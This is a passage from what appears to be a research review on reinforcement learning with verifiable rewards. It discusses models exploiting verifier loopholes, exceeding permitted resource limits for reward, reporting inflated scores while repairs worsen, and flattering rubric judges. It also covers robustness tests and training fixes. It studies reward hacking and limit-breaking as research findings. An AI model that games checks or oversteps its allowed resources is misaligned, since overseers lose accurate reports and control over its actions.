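| Repairing and certifying a piece of work | 1 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Allocating a shared budget | 24 of 48 | 42 of 48 |
| Outside requests, in nine cases with no violations before training | 0 of 36 | 32 of 36 |

These violations are more like verifier loopholes than recalled answers, and not all of them harm the work. Extra requests let the model complete more real work than it was permitted to do. But in the repair task, the actual repairs got worse while the reported score approached its maximum.

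Shen describes the last row as the emergence of violations, but there is limited evidence that the behavior is entirely new. Shen chose the nine cases from a set of 12 because the model had not broken the limit in four attempts at each. A case with a true violation rate of 20% would show no violations in four attempts 41% of the time. The base model also exceeded the same kind of limit in other cases. Training probably spread a known type of violation to cases where it had been rare or absent, and four attempts per case are too few to tell whether it was rare or absent.

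The violations also became common when few of the training tasks rewarded them, but more slowly. After equal amounts of training on the outside-request tasks, the model broke the limit and profited from it in 81% of attempts if all the training tasks had a restrictive limit, and in 19% if a quarter of them did. But with a quarter, the share reached 98% after 128 updates. The remaining tasks did little to prevent this, because they allowed the model to use more resources and rewarded it for doing so. The model practised the same actions on those tasks and only had to ignore the limit where one applied.

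When Shen subtracted a fixed penalty for any violation from the start of training, the model broke the limit in 8% of attempts on the request tasks. The rate was 27% before training and 75% after training without the penalty. As in the position experiment, the habit was harder to remove than to prevent. When a model had already learned to break the limit, continued training with the same penalty left violations in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 without it.

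### How a reward on one question changes others

Zhang's result fits the view that models inherit their violations, and Shen's fits the view that training amplifies them. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest that the disagreement comes partly from differences in how many questions reward the same wrong answer. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so rewarding a wrong answer on one can make it more or less likely on the others.

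The experiment used a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer exactly. It learned the 64 multiplications from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and for each one the verifier accepted the correct product and one chosen wrong answer. In some runs, every question had its own accepted wrong answer. In others, groups of questions shared one, with the largest group containing all 64. The number of errors in the verifier was the same in every run.

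Suppose the model gives a certain wrong answer equally often on every question, and updates carry over equally between all questions. Let u be the share of questions on which the verifier accepts the wrong answer, and V the share of all answers that currently earn a reward. Where the verifier accepts the wrong answer, its advantage is 1 − V, and where the verifier rejects it, the advantage is −V. The average push is then proportional to

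$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V = u-V$$

If 60% of answers earn a reward, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts on 80% of questions gets a push of +0.2, and one that it accepts on 30% gets −0.3. Once 90% of answers earn a reward, the push on the more widely accepted answer also becomes negative, at −0.1. Training can therefore amplify a widely accepted error early and suppress it later. In their full calculation, Li and colleagues weight each question by how often the model gives the wrong answer to it and how strongly the update carries over. They also find other influences of similar size, so the formula indicates a direction but cannot predict the final result.

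In the experiment, wrong answers that the verifier accepted made up 12.8% of the rewarded answers before training. When each of these wrong answers was accepted for only one question, training cut their share to 2.5%. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 questions, the share rose to 16.0%, but the ten runs varied so much that the rise could be chance. With triple the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by about 60 percentage points on average. At still higher rates, training amplified even the wrong answers accepted for only one question, so whether training removes or amplifies errors depends on the learning rate as well as on the verifier.

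Li and colleagues confirmed with a control experiment that the effect comes from shared parameters. When they gave each question its own copy of the network, the number of questions on which the same error was accepted made almost no difference.

Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted one shared error on all 64 questions and a different, question-specific error on each. Both repairs eliminated the same number of mistakes. At the lower learning rate, removing the shared error brought the model to 98.7% accuracy, while removing the specific errors brought it to 90.9%. At the higher rate, the difference was 38 percentage points. A shared error can therefore do more damage than an equal number of question-specific ones, which a count of the verifier's mistakes would not show.

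The result suggests why the position shortcut spreads so easily. During the biased training, the verifier accepted A on every question, so u was 1. Shuffling the options lowers u to about 0.25, so training pushes a model away from A once it gets more than a quarter of its answers right. Zhang's faulty tests accept different wrong programs on different tasks, which puts u near zero. The formula predicts that training would suppress those programs, but their share stayed flat. Li and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and have not measured u in a real language model. In their experiment, a shared error is one identical answer, but a language model can make the same kind of mistake in many different words.

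### What decides the outcome

The effect of the reward is the clearest, because researchers have changed the reward while keeping the starting model the same. Shuffling the options kept models from choosing by position, and checking renamed tasks kept them from listing labels. The important factor is how much more reward a shortcut earns than honest work, and a verifier can make many errors without creating such a difference. In Zhang's experiment, a wrong program that passed earned the same reward as a correct one, so the model gained nothing by switching between them. In Shen's experiment, the model could always earn more by breaking the limit.

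Competence affects the size of that difference, since a model that usually succeeds honestly has little to gain from a shortcut. The larger Qwen2.5 models and GPT-5 fit this account, but they differ from the other models in more than competence. Bottman and Oblomkov come closer to a direct test. On their harder logic puzzles, generous early training kept the model honest after the reward was cut. That training had raised the success rate of the model's honest attempts from 66% to 77%, but it had also made the model more settled on the puzzles where the conclusion does follow, so competence may not be the only reason the model stayed honest.

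How common a shortcut is at the start mainly affects how long it takes to spread. In the simple model of competing strategies, a shortcut that starts at 0.1% of rollouts takes about six times as long to reach half of them as one that starts at 25%, given the same difference in reward. So a favoured letter can take over quickly, while a list of labels may go unnoticed for hundreds of steps. A low starting rate offers little protection in a long run. In Shen's experiments, a violation that the base model committed in 1 of 48 attempts appeared in all 48 after training, while one that it committed in half of its attempts rose to 42 of 48.

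All of these training experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The GPT-5 results show that much more capable models also use such shortcuts, but they don't show whether reward, competence and starting frequency have the same relative importance in those models.

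## Does the training make models less sensitive to wording and irrelevant detail?

Most training sets don't contain a planted shortcut, such as a correct answer that is always A, but a model may still depend on the familiar wording of a problem or use a number only because the question mentions it. Researchers can test for this by changing the wording or adding an irrelevant detail, then comparing the model before and after RLVR. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that training reduces this sensitivity.

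### What does the answer depend on?

Fu and colleagues changed one thing at a time and checked whether a model's accuracy fell. In one test, they replaced its written reasoning with random reasoning before it gave its answer. In another, they added a misleading hint to the question, such as "I think the answer is w", where w was wrong. A model that reasons soundly should do worse with random reasoning and ignore the hint. The results of the two tests together give four possible causal structures:

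| Structure | Does random reasoning lower accuracy? | Does a wrong hint lower accuracy? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain (ideal) | Yes | No | The reasoning produces the answer |
| Common cause | No | Yes | The reasoning justifies an answer the model reached in another way |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | The answer depends on both the reasoning and the hint |
| Isolation | No | No | The answer comes from the question alone, perhaps from memory |

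When DeepSeek-R1 multiplied three-digit numbers, for example, random reasoning cut its accuracy from 99.0% to 65.2%. A wrong hint cut it only to 98.2%, which could be chance, so this case is a causal chain. When GPT-4 added nine-digit numbers, random reasoning made almost no difference, but a wrong hint cut its accuracy from 99.8% to 82.6%, so this case is a common cause.

The researchers tested five conventional models and five reasoning models on six tasks each. The conventional models showed the ideal structure in 9 of 30 cases (30%), compared with 19 of 30 (63%) for the reasoning models. Three of the reasoning models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and each showed the ideal structure on three of the six tasks. The other two, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were trained with RLVR, and each showed it on five.

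The difference between 30% and 63% partly reflects which models were in each group. The conventional group included two Llama 2 models from 2023, one of which never showed the ideal structure. A fairer comparison uses three models built on Qwen2.5-32B. The instruction-tuned and distilled versions each showed the ideal structure on three tasks, and QwQ-32B showed it on five. The two-task difference favours RLVR, but it is small, and the developers also used different training data.

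The labels also depend on statistical significance. Random reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy on one logic test by 4.9 points, but this did not count as an effect because the test had only 204 problems. A smaller drop of 1.8 points did count when a wrong hint lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on addition. The "isolation" label also doesn't necessarily mean that a model recalled the answer from memory, since it may be able to solve an easy problem without its written reasoning.

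### Training runs on a small model

Fu and colleagues got better evidence about the cause by training models themselves. They ran GRPO for 2,000 steps on mathematics problems, starting once from the Qwen2.5-3B base model and once from Instruct, its instruction-tuned version. They measured sensitivity as, in effect, the share of accuracy lost when the input changed:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{acc(original)} - \text{acc(altered)}}{\text{acc(original)}}$$

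The table shows the share lost to a wrong hint before and after GRPO. The last three tasks are tests of logic.

| Task | Starting from the base model | Starting from the Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17.9% → 0.2% | 13.1% → 0% |
| Addition | 94.9% → 59.4% | 7.2% → 20.4% |
| Multiplication | 87.7% → 16.5% | 6.3% → 9.0% |
| ProofWriter | 46.8% → 4.9% | 11.2% → 1.5% |
| FOLIO | 18.9% → 0.9% | 3.8% → 0% |
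| LogiQA | 69.6% → 10.4% | 3.1% → 1.9% |

The base model became less sensitive to hints on every task, including the logic tests, which were unlike its training problems. The Instruct model became less sensitive on four tasks but more sensitive on both arithmetic tasks. On addition, the share it lost reached 58.1% at step 1,000 before falling to 20.4%, so the result depends heavily on when training stops.

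Other training can also reduce this sensitivity. The Instruct model was already less sensitive on addition, multiplication and LogiQA before this GRPO training than the base model was after 2,000 steps of it.

The number of tasks with the ideal structure rose from none to two for the base model and from one to four for the Instruct model. One of the Instruct model's three gains was LogiQA, where the hint's effect fell by little more than a percentage point, just enough to stop being significant.

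### Adding irrelevant numbers

Fu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini add one or two irrelevant numerical conditions to each MATH-500 problem. For example, one problem defines a function f(x) and asks for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0). The altered version also states that a = 7 and b = −5, although neither letter appears in the function. The Instruct model lost 39% of its accuracy to such additions before GRPO training and about 17% after 2,000 steps.

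A relative measure like this can fall simply because accuracy on the original problems rises. Here, the absolute loss almost certainly fell too. It could have stayed the same only if accuracy on the original problems had more than doubled, but the model's average accuracy over the six tasks rose only from 59% to 62%. Some of the added conditions may have made a problem confusing, but every checkpoint was tested on the same ones, so they cannot explain the improvement.

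Memorisation is harder to rule out. Wu and colleagues found strong evidence that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included many MATH-500 problems. A model that became better at recognising a familiar problem despite the added words would also lose less accuracy. Repeating the test on problems newer than the model would help distinguish this from better reasoning.

Fu and colleagues also report that checkpoints with more ideal structures tended to be less affected by irrelevant conditions (correlation −0.68, p = 0.065). That p-value fits eight data points, so the calculation apparently includes the two starting models, whose changes are zero by definition. With only the six trained checkpoints, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.14. The link is plausible, but two training runs are too few to establish it.

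They then compared RLVR with distillation by training Qwen2.5-3B with each method on the same problems. The distilled model scored higher on the original MATH-500 problems, but the RLVR model scored higher once the irrelevant conditions were added. In a released 1.5-billion-parameter model, RLVR after distillation raised scores on both versions of the problems and narrowed the gap between them, but the gap remained substantial. These results suggest that RLVR can weaken dependence on surface features, at least in small models and for added irrelevant conditions.

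### Rewording the same problem

RLVR appears less helpful in a test of paraphrases. In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took 100 competition problems and created three paraphrases of each, three versions with changed numbers, and translations into five languages. (This is not the Li group that studied shared verifier errors.) Each model had 16 attempts at every version.

They measured fragility on the paraphrases. A problem is fragile if the model solves at least one of its three paraphrases but not all three, and the fragile share is

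$$\text{fragile share} = \frac{N_{any}-N_{all}}{N_{any}}$$

where N_any is the number of problems with at least one solved paraphrase and N_all is the number with all three solved.

| Model | At least one solved | All three solved | Fragile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B, base | 22 | 5 | 77% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, after SFT | 46 | 21 | 54% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, released GRPO model | 45 | 20 | 56% |
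| Qwen3-8B, base | 55 | 33 | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B, after SFT | 81 | 65 | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, released model | 90 | 87 | 3% |

The GRPO version of DeepSeekMath was no more consistent than the version that Li and colleagues trained with SFT. Each had 25 fragile problems. The GRPO model did slightly worse on some translations. It solved 27 problems in Spanish and 4 in Swahili, while the SFT model solved 33 and 9.

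This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GRPO. DeepSeek applied GRPO to its own SFT model, which had learned from different examples and was not tested. GRPO might have increased or decreased that model's consistency. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they compared whole training histories rather than single changes.

The released Qwen3-8B was far more consistent, but this is not direct evidence that RLVR helps, because Alibaba trained the released 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models by distillation. These models first imitated answers from larger models, then wrote their own answers and learned to match the larger models' token probabilities. The larger models had gone through reinforcement learning, which may have contributed indirectly to the consistency.

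Higher accuracy alone can reduce the fragile share, even without distillation from a reinforcement-trained Qwen3 teacher. Suppose wording makes no difference, and a model solves every paraphrase of a problem in 5% of attempts. It has a 56% chance of solving any one paraphrase within 16 attempts, so it will often solve some and miss others by luck, and the expected fragile share is 81%. If the model succeeds in 20% of attempts, the share falls to 8%, although wording still makes no difference. Some of the improvement in the Qwen3 models, and in DeepSeekMath after its base stage, may therefore reflect better mathematics rather than less dependence on wording.

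### Becoming tied to the training prompt

In experiments with models that read images as well as text, RLVR made the models more sensitive to the wording of instructions. In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO. They tested the models before and after training on seven benchmarks of questions about exam problems, medical images and documents, using the prompt template from training and up to 15 others with the same meaning.

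Switching from the training template to other templates hardly changed the base models' average accuracy. After GRPO, the same switch lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. The trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 2.3 points higher than its base model with the training template, but 0.6 points lower with the others. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, it went from 5.1 points above its base model to 1.0 point below.

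The base models did not have this sensitivity, so the training created it rather than amplifying an old habit. Tang and colleagues attribute it to the reward and the training template. The verifier gave zero for either a wrong format or a wrong answer, so the reward did not distinguish the two. The training also used a single template, so a model that followed instructions in general would have earned the same reward as one that had learned only that template's format.

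Some of the lost accuracy may come from formatting rather than reasoning, because the templates can ask for the answer in different forms. Chang and colleagues found a similar failure in text models that kept putting their answers in a box after the prompt asked for hash signs. A misformatted answer still fails the user, but the model may understand the reworded question as well as before.

*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied another irrelevant feature, the persona that a prompt assigns to the model, such as a mathematician or a kindergartener. It scored each model by dividing its accuracy under its worst persona by its accuracy under its best, so a score of 1 means that the persona makes no difference. Among released models, Qwen3 scored higher than Llama 3 and Gemma 3, and the paper takes this as a sign that RLVR helps. But only the 32-billion-parameter model of the five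 Qwen3 models tested had gone through RLVR, while the others were distilled.

There is a theoretical reason to expect RLVR to help. If training penalizes drift from the original model, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor under every persona, which helps the weaker personas more. If the factor were 10, accuracies of 29% and 46% would become 80% and 89%, and the stability score would rise from 0.63 to 0.90. This holds only if training includes all the personas.

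Oh and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K without personas and found much smaller effects:

| Test | Stability before RLVR | Stability after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.956 | 0.959 |
| MATH-500 | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| Easy programming problems | 0.741 | 0.721 |

On MATH-500, the worst persona's accuracy rose from 28.6% to 34.0% and the best persona's from 46.0% to 49.6%. SFT on the same training problems produced a higher stability score, 0.805, but mostly by lowering the best persona's accuracy to 37.2%, so a higher stability score does not necessarily mean a better model.

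### A sound strategy that does not carry over

Even when RLVR teaches a sound method, the model may not use it on harder problems. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function and one of its outputs, and asked for inputs that would produce that output. One function replaces each digit with the difference between it and the next, wrapping round at the end. If the output is 22, the model can work out that the two digits must differ by 2 and answer 20, 31 or 42, which Pang and Wang call derivation. It can also guess whole strings and check each one, which they call enumeration.

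They trained the model on outputs of four to six digits, asking for two solutions each time. On new functions of the same kind, it solved about 91% of problems and used derivation in 85% of its answers. They then made the problems harder in four ways:

- by asking for three to six solutions
- by using outputs of six to ten digits
- by making both of these changes together
- by using functions that changed the length of the string.

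The model used derivation less than half the time on all of these changes except the mildest, which only asked for more solutions. Its accuracy stayed above 80% on that change but fell to 6% on functions that changed the string's length. In most of its failures, it kept guessing until it ran out of tokens. Two more training runs gave similar results.

The model seemed to choose its strategy before it had analysed the problem. A simple classifier could predict whether the model would derive or enumerate from its internal activity at the start of its reasoning, and did so better than the function and type of test alone would allow. This suggests that the choice depended on how the problem looked, not on what the model found when it worked through the code.

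Pang and Wang point out that this is neither reward hacking nor a lack of ability, because the model had earned its reward with the sound method. But enumeration explains only some of the failures. When they added training problems with only one solution, the model used derivation in an average of 93% of its answers, over three runs, on the functions that changed the string's length. Yet its accuracy rose only from 5% to 22%, so it must also have made many mistakes while deriving.

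The experiment compares easy and hard problems after training, so it doesn't show that RLVR made enumeration more common on the hard ones. It does show that a model that usually reasons soundly on familiar problems may not do so on unfamiliar ones. The evidence comes from one base model, which Pang and Wang chose because the task was neither too easy nor too hard for it.

### What tests of leading models can show

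Some of the strongest models of early 2026 coped well with large changes to a problem's text. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) altered problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways, such as reversing the words, inserting "not not" before adjectives, or writing the text back and forth across a grid. The prompt explained how to undo the change when the method wasn't obvious. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B-Thinking and 53% for Nemotron-7B, two open reasoning models. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer many of the prompts.

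Most of these changes test whether a model can decode scrambled text, which is a different skill from ignoring a change of wording. All the models handled substituted words relatively well, and the open ones failed mainly on reversed text, ciphers and grids. When the text ran back and forth across the rows of a grid, Gemini scored 99% on AIME 2024 and Qwen3 scored 16%. When it ran up and down the columns, Gemini scored 65% and Qwen3 about 1%. Answers that reached the 32,000-token limit also counted as wrong, so a model could lose points because decoding took too long, even if its mathematics was sound.

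Smaller changes usually cause smaller losses. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that changing names or numbers in 1,000 grade-school problems lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 1.3 points. In *Magenta* (2026), paraphrasing the AIME 2026 problems lowered the score of K2-Horizon-375B from 90.0% to 86.7% and that of K2-Horizon-7B from 80.0% to 70.0%. The exam has 30 problems, so the larger model lost one and the smaller model lost three, a difference that could easily be chance.

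None of these results shows whether RLVR made a model more robust. Suppose a trained model loses 3% of its accuracy when the wording changes. If it lost 10% just before RLVR, the training probably reduced its sensitivity. If it lost nothing, as was nearly true of the vision-language base models, the training increased it. Golikov and colleagues tested only finished models, which also differ in size, pretraining data and SFT, and any of these differences could explain why GPT-5.4 is more robust than Nemotron-7B. A very capable model may also still answer a confusing prompt correctly, but less efficiently.

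The result can also depend on the type of paraphrase. *FormInv* (2026) tested nine leading models on reworded mathematics and found that their rankings changed with the type. GPT-4o never failed on one type, while a Claude model sometimes did. But when models had to recognise a definition written out in full, GPT-4o failed 10% of the time and Claude 6% to 8%. A before-and-after test of RLVR that used only one kind of rewording could therefore miss sensitivity to other kinds.

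## Which changes to training weaken shortcuts?

Shuffling answer positions or using a stricter verifier can keep a shortcut from earning more reward than a sound method, but researchers have to find the flaw first. They have also changed the starting model, the training problems and the reward in ways that might encourage sound reasoning more generally. All of these training experiments used open models with at most 8 billion parameters.

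### Teaching reasoning before RLVR

A model can earn full reward before it has learned much. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on eight mathematics problems. They recorded the saturation step, the first step at which the reward reached 99% of its highest value in the run. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct saturated at step 55, after gaining 10.8 points on MATH-500, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at step 302, after gaining 29.7.

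A model can earn full reward on eight problems by memorising eight answers. After that, the reward gives no further training signal, so fast memorisation leaves little time for a sound method to become more common. In separate runs on 2,048 problems, Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct answers in the answer key with the model's most common wrong answer to each problem. Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with a mostly wrong key as with a correct one.

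The researchers suspected that the Llama model's reasoning did not support its answers. To measure this, they had another language model label each rollout aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, based on whether the reasoning was consistent with the final answer and contained the information needed to justify it. The faithfulness rate was the share of correct answers labelled aligned. On mathematics, this rate was much lower for Llama than for the Qwen models. The rate was less useful for predicting how much a model learned on science and graph problems. All the models had high rates on science problems, and on graph problems Llama's rate was similar to that of Qwen2.5-Math, which learned more.

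Comparing Llama with Qwen is also risky because Qwen's gains on MATH-500 may come partly from recall and from recovery from a low starting score. Rahman and colleagues therefore changed the Llama model itself, running SFT on Llama3.2-3B with 43,500 mathematics problems and either long reasoning traces or only the final written solutions. They did the same with a version first pretrained further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then trained each model with RLVR, using eight problems, an answer key that was wrong for 70% of the problems, or rewards for matching the model's own most common answer.

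| Training before RLVR | Eight problems | 70% wrong key | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on solutions | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| SFT on reasoning traces | Modest gain | No clear gain | Modest gain |
| Extra pretraining, then SFT on solutions | No clear gain | Modest gain | No clear gain |
| Extra pretraining, then SFT on reasoning traces | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

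SFT on reasoning traces also raised the faithfulness rate and delayed saturation. Rahman and colleagues conclude that models need this SFT to learn substantially from weak rewards, and that extra pretraining increases its effect. However, reasoning traces teach a model new methods as well as more faithful explanations, and these contained nearly four times as many tokens as the solutions. The experiment therefore shows that the SFT helps, but not that it helps by making explanations more faithful.

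### Adding misleading captions

Another approach is to include training problems on which the shortcut fails. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about pictures but rely too heavily on accompanying text. For example, a model might be asked how many chairs a picture shows when the caption gives the wrong number.

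One study trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on about 49,000 questions, most of them about counting and the positions of objects. In one run, 40% of the counting and position questions came with extra text, split equally among correct captions, wrong captions, correct beginnings to the model's reasoning and wrong beginnings. The comparison run used the same questions without the extra text. The correct text was important because a model that saw only wrong captions could have learned to reject every caption without looking at the picture.

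After the comparison run, wrong captions greatly reduced the model's accuracy. After training with the extra text, the model was almost as accurate with a wrong caption as without one. In some answers, it described the picture again and contradicted the caption. This training helped much less when the model's reasoning began with a mistake, although it had practised on such cases too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models can treat a caption as optional but tend to continue reasoning that appears to be their own.

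The model's reasoning and final answers generally became less consistent during training, with or without the extra text. Zhao and colleagues measured this by having Qwen3-32B judge whether the conclusion of the reasoning matched the final answer. Among released models, those that best withstood misleading text were also the least consistent. A model can answer correctly after a wrong beginning by ignoring its own written reasoning, so accuracy on altered questions does not prove that the reasoning is sound.

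Zhao and colleagues then rewarded a correct answer only if the reasoning agreed with it. On the ordinary training questions, this kept accuracy and consistency from diverging, but the model tended to follow misleading text. Combining this reward with the added captions made training unstable and often led the model to copy the captions. For example, the model was shown a picture of carrot sticks with a caption that called them celery, and it repeated "celery sticks" in both its reasoning and its answer. The model trained with captions but no consistency reward identified the carrots.

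The new reward can favour copying. Suppose half the captions are correct, so a model that copies them is right 50% of the time, while a model that examines the picture is right 75% of the time. When only the answer counts, the model that examines the picture is rewarded more often. But if its reasoning agrees with its answer in only 60% of those correct cases, it is rewarded 45% of the time under the new rule. The copying model is still rewarded 50% of the time, because reasoning copied from a caption always agrees with an answer copied from it.

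The consistency reward also requires a judge to read the rollouts, which makes training considerably more expensive. Zhao and colleagues warn that differences between random seeds were sometimes larger than differences between training sets, so small effects in these runs may be due to chance.

### Practising on flawed reasoning

Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, tried a similar approach with text alone. They had GPT-4o-mini write a first step containing one error, and Qwen3-4B had to continue from there. One such step gives each interior angle of a regular n-sided polygon as 180n/(n − 2) degrees instead of 180(n − 2)/n. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a model that relied on the first step would usually receive less reward than one that corrected the error.

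Amjith and colleagues trained a model on a set of 500 competition problems that included flawed steps. The comparison run used the same problems and settings without the flawed steps. They tested each model on 100 other problems, both in their original form and with a flawed first step.

| Training | Original problems | With a flawed first step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| GRPO without flawed steps | 41% | 19% |
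| GRPO with calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| GRPO with reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| GRPO with both kinds of error | 41% | 24% |

Training with both kinds of error beat ordinary GRPO by five problems out of 100 on the flawed versions. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of that difference is almost six problems, so chance could easily explain it. The one-problem drop after ordinary GRPO is even weaker evidence that RLVR makes models easier to mislead. Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that the error bars overlap too much for strong conclusions.

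The runs may also have been too limited to show a larger effect, with 150 steps and only two rollouts per problem. If a model recovers from a flawed step 20% of the time, its two rollouts will both succeed or both fail 68% of the time, and those pairs give GRPO no training signal.

### Rewarding correct steps

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded individual claims in a model's reasoning as well as its final answer, a method they call verifiable process supervision (VPS). They tested it mainly on choosing the best move in chess, because the chess program Stockfish can check a model's claims about a position.

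They first ran SFT on 10,000 examples to teach the models a fixed format. For each candidate move, the model states whether it captures a piece or gives check, how play might continue, and how likely the player is to win. A simple program can then find each claim and compare it with the rules of chess or with Stockfish's analysis. The reward during GRPO is

$$R = R_{form} + R_{acc} + \lambda\sum_k w_k r_k$$

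R_form rewards the correct format, and R_acc rewards a good choice of move. Each r_k is a score from 0 to 1 for one kind of claim, and the weights w_k sum to 1. λ sets how much the reasoning counts, and was 1. During training, the weights shift towards the kinds of claim that are hardest for the model.

Suppose the model estimates an 87% chance of winning after a move and Stockfish estimates 82%. The claim scores 1 if the estimates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the score falls steadily to 0 at a difference of 10 points, so this 5-point difference scores about 0.5. A model that chooses a good move but invents the analysis therefore gets a lower reward than one that chooses the same move and analyses it accurately.

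The comparison run started from the same SFT model but did not reward the reasoning. In the table, "consistency" is how often the model chose the move with the best chance of winning according to its own analysis.

| Model | Training | Best move chosen | Average error in win rates (points) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | SFT only | 21.2% | 31.0 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT, then ordinary GRPO | 53.4% | 45.2 | 72.1% |
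| Qwen3-8B | VPS | 53.6% | 21.8 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT only | 21.5% | 34.6 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT, then ordinary GRPO | 54.1% | 73.2 | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | VPS | 54.5% | 28.6 | 98.5% |

Ordinary GRPO improved the moves as much as VPS did, but it made the analysis worse. Some of that decline may come from missing win rates, which Kim and colleagues counted as errors of 100 points. After ordinary GRPO, the smaller Qwen3-4B had an average error of 100 points and zero consistency, which suggests that it had stopped giving usable win rates altogether. Ordinary GRPO didn't reward win rates, and a model that leaves them out isn't necessarily reasoning badly.

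Better evidence comes from changing the model's written analysis before it chooses a move. When Kim and colleagues altered the order of the win rates, the final choice changed in 94% of positions after VPS but only 42% after ordinary GRPO. The VPS model's choice therefore depended more on what it had written. However, the model was not less sensitive to the prompt after VPS. When the prompt allowed free-form reasoning, accuracy fell by 4.8 points after VPS and by 4.1 points after ordinary GRPO, which contradicts Kim and colleagues' claim that VPS reduced the loss of accuracy under other prompts.

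The results on GSM8K were similar. Qwen3-0.6B reached about 76% accuracy with either reward, but VPS raised the share of correct arithmetic steps from 66% to 91% and the share of final answers that matched the reasoning from 62% to 89%. Improving the written reasoning did not clearly raise accuracy on either task.

VPS added only 20 seconds to a training step of about 610 seconds, because Stockfish had analysed the positions in advance. Preparing the examples and finding a subject in which a program can check intermediate claims takes more effort. The new reward could also encourage a model to repeat one move that it can analyse well, or to analyse only one move, which makes its choice automatically consistent. Kim and colleagues ignored repeated moves when they measured the quality of the reasoning, and by that count Qwen3-8B analysed an average of 3.1 different moves after VPS, compared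 with 1.6 after ordinary GRPO, so it does not seem to have done either.

### Marking the reasoning with a rubric

Most mathematical solutions have no fixed format that a simple program can check. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model to mark whole solutions. They wanted to reduce "miracle steps", where a model jumps to a correct result that its working does not justify. In one of their examples, a wrong equation gives x = −827, and the next line states the correct answer, x = 73.

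Some of these jumps may come from memory. Mang and colleagues made a model give only a final answer and checked whether the correct one was among its 64 most likely answers. It was for 83% of the problems where the model had used a miracle step, and for 63% of those where its reasoning had other flaws. They note that easier problems or educated guesses could also contribute to this difference.

The new reward scores each solution against a rubric, a marking scheme out of 10 that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for each problem. A rubric might give points for checking that a divisor is not zero or for proving that there are no other solutions. A version of Qwen3-4B, trained to mark solutions the way Gemini does, assigns the scores. If a remembered answer gets 3 points and a full derivation gets 9, they receive rewards of 0.3 and 0.9 instead of 1 each, so training reinforces the derivation more.

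Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on about 9,000 problems, once with rubric rewards and once with ordinary rewards for correct answers. They measured verified pass@k, which, like CoT-Pass@K, requires sound reasoning as well as a correct answer. On AIME 2024, verified pass@1024 was 26.7% with ordinary rewards and 62.6% with rubric rewards. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 across their tests, while errors that did not affect the final answer rose from 67 to 118. They attribute that rise to longer solutions, which leave more room for small mistakes.

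Gemini wrote the rubrics, marked the examples used to train the scorer, and judged the final solutions, so the trained model may have learned to produce solutions that Gemini rates highly. Human checks found that Gemini's judgements were fairly accurate and did not favour the rubric-trained model, but the experiment cannot separate the benefit of rubrics from that of a stronger model's help.

Fewer miracle steps also don't prove that the model relies less on memory, because it could recall an answer and then write a convincing derivation that leads to it. The scorer could miss this, since 17.6% of the solutions that received full marks still contained flawed reasoning.

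The method needs one Gemini call to write each rubric, further calls to mark the scorer's training examples, and a run of the scorer on every rollout. Mang and colleagues also kept only the training problems that Gemini, the stronger model, answered correctly.

### When the model learns to please the judge

A judge that reads the reasoning can create new shortcuts of its own. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents the judge's score as

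$$J = r_{true} + B + \epsilon$$

where r_true is the real quality of the answer, B is the effect of the judge's biases, and ε is random error. The biases may favour long answers, flattery or claims that the answer has passed a check. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the average of B.

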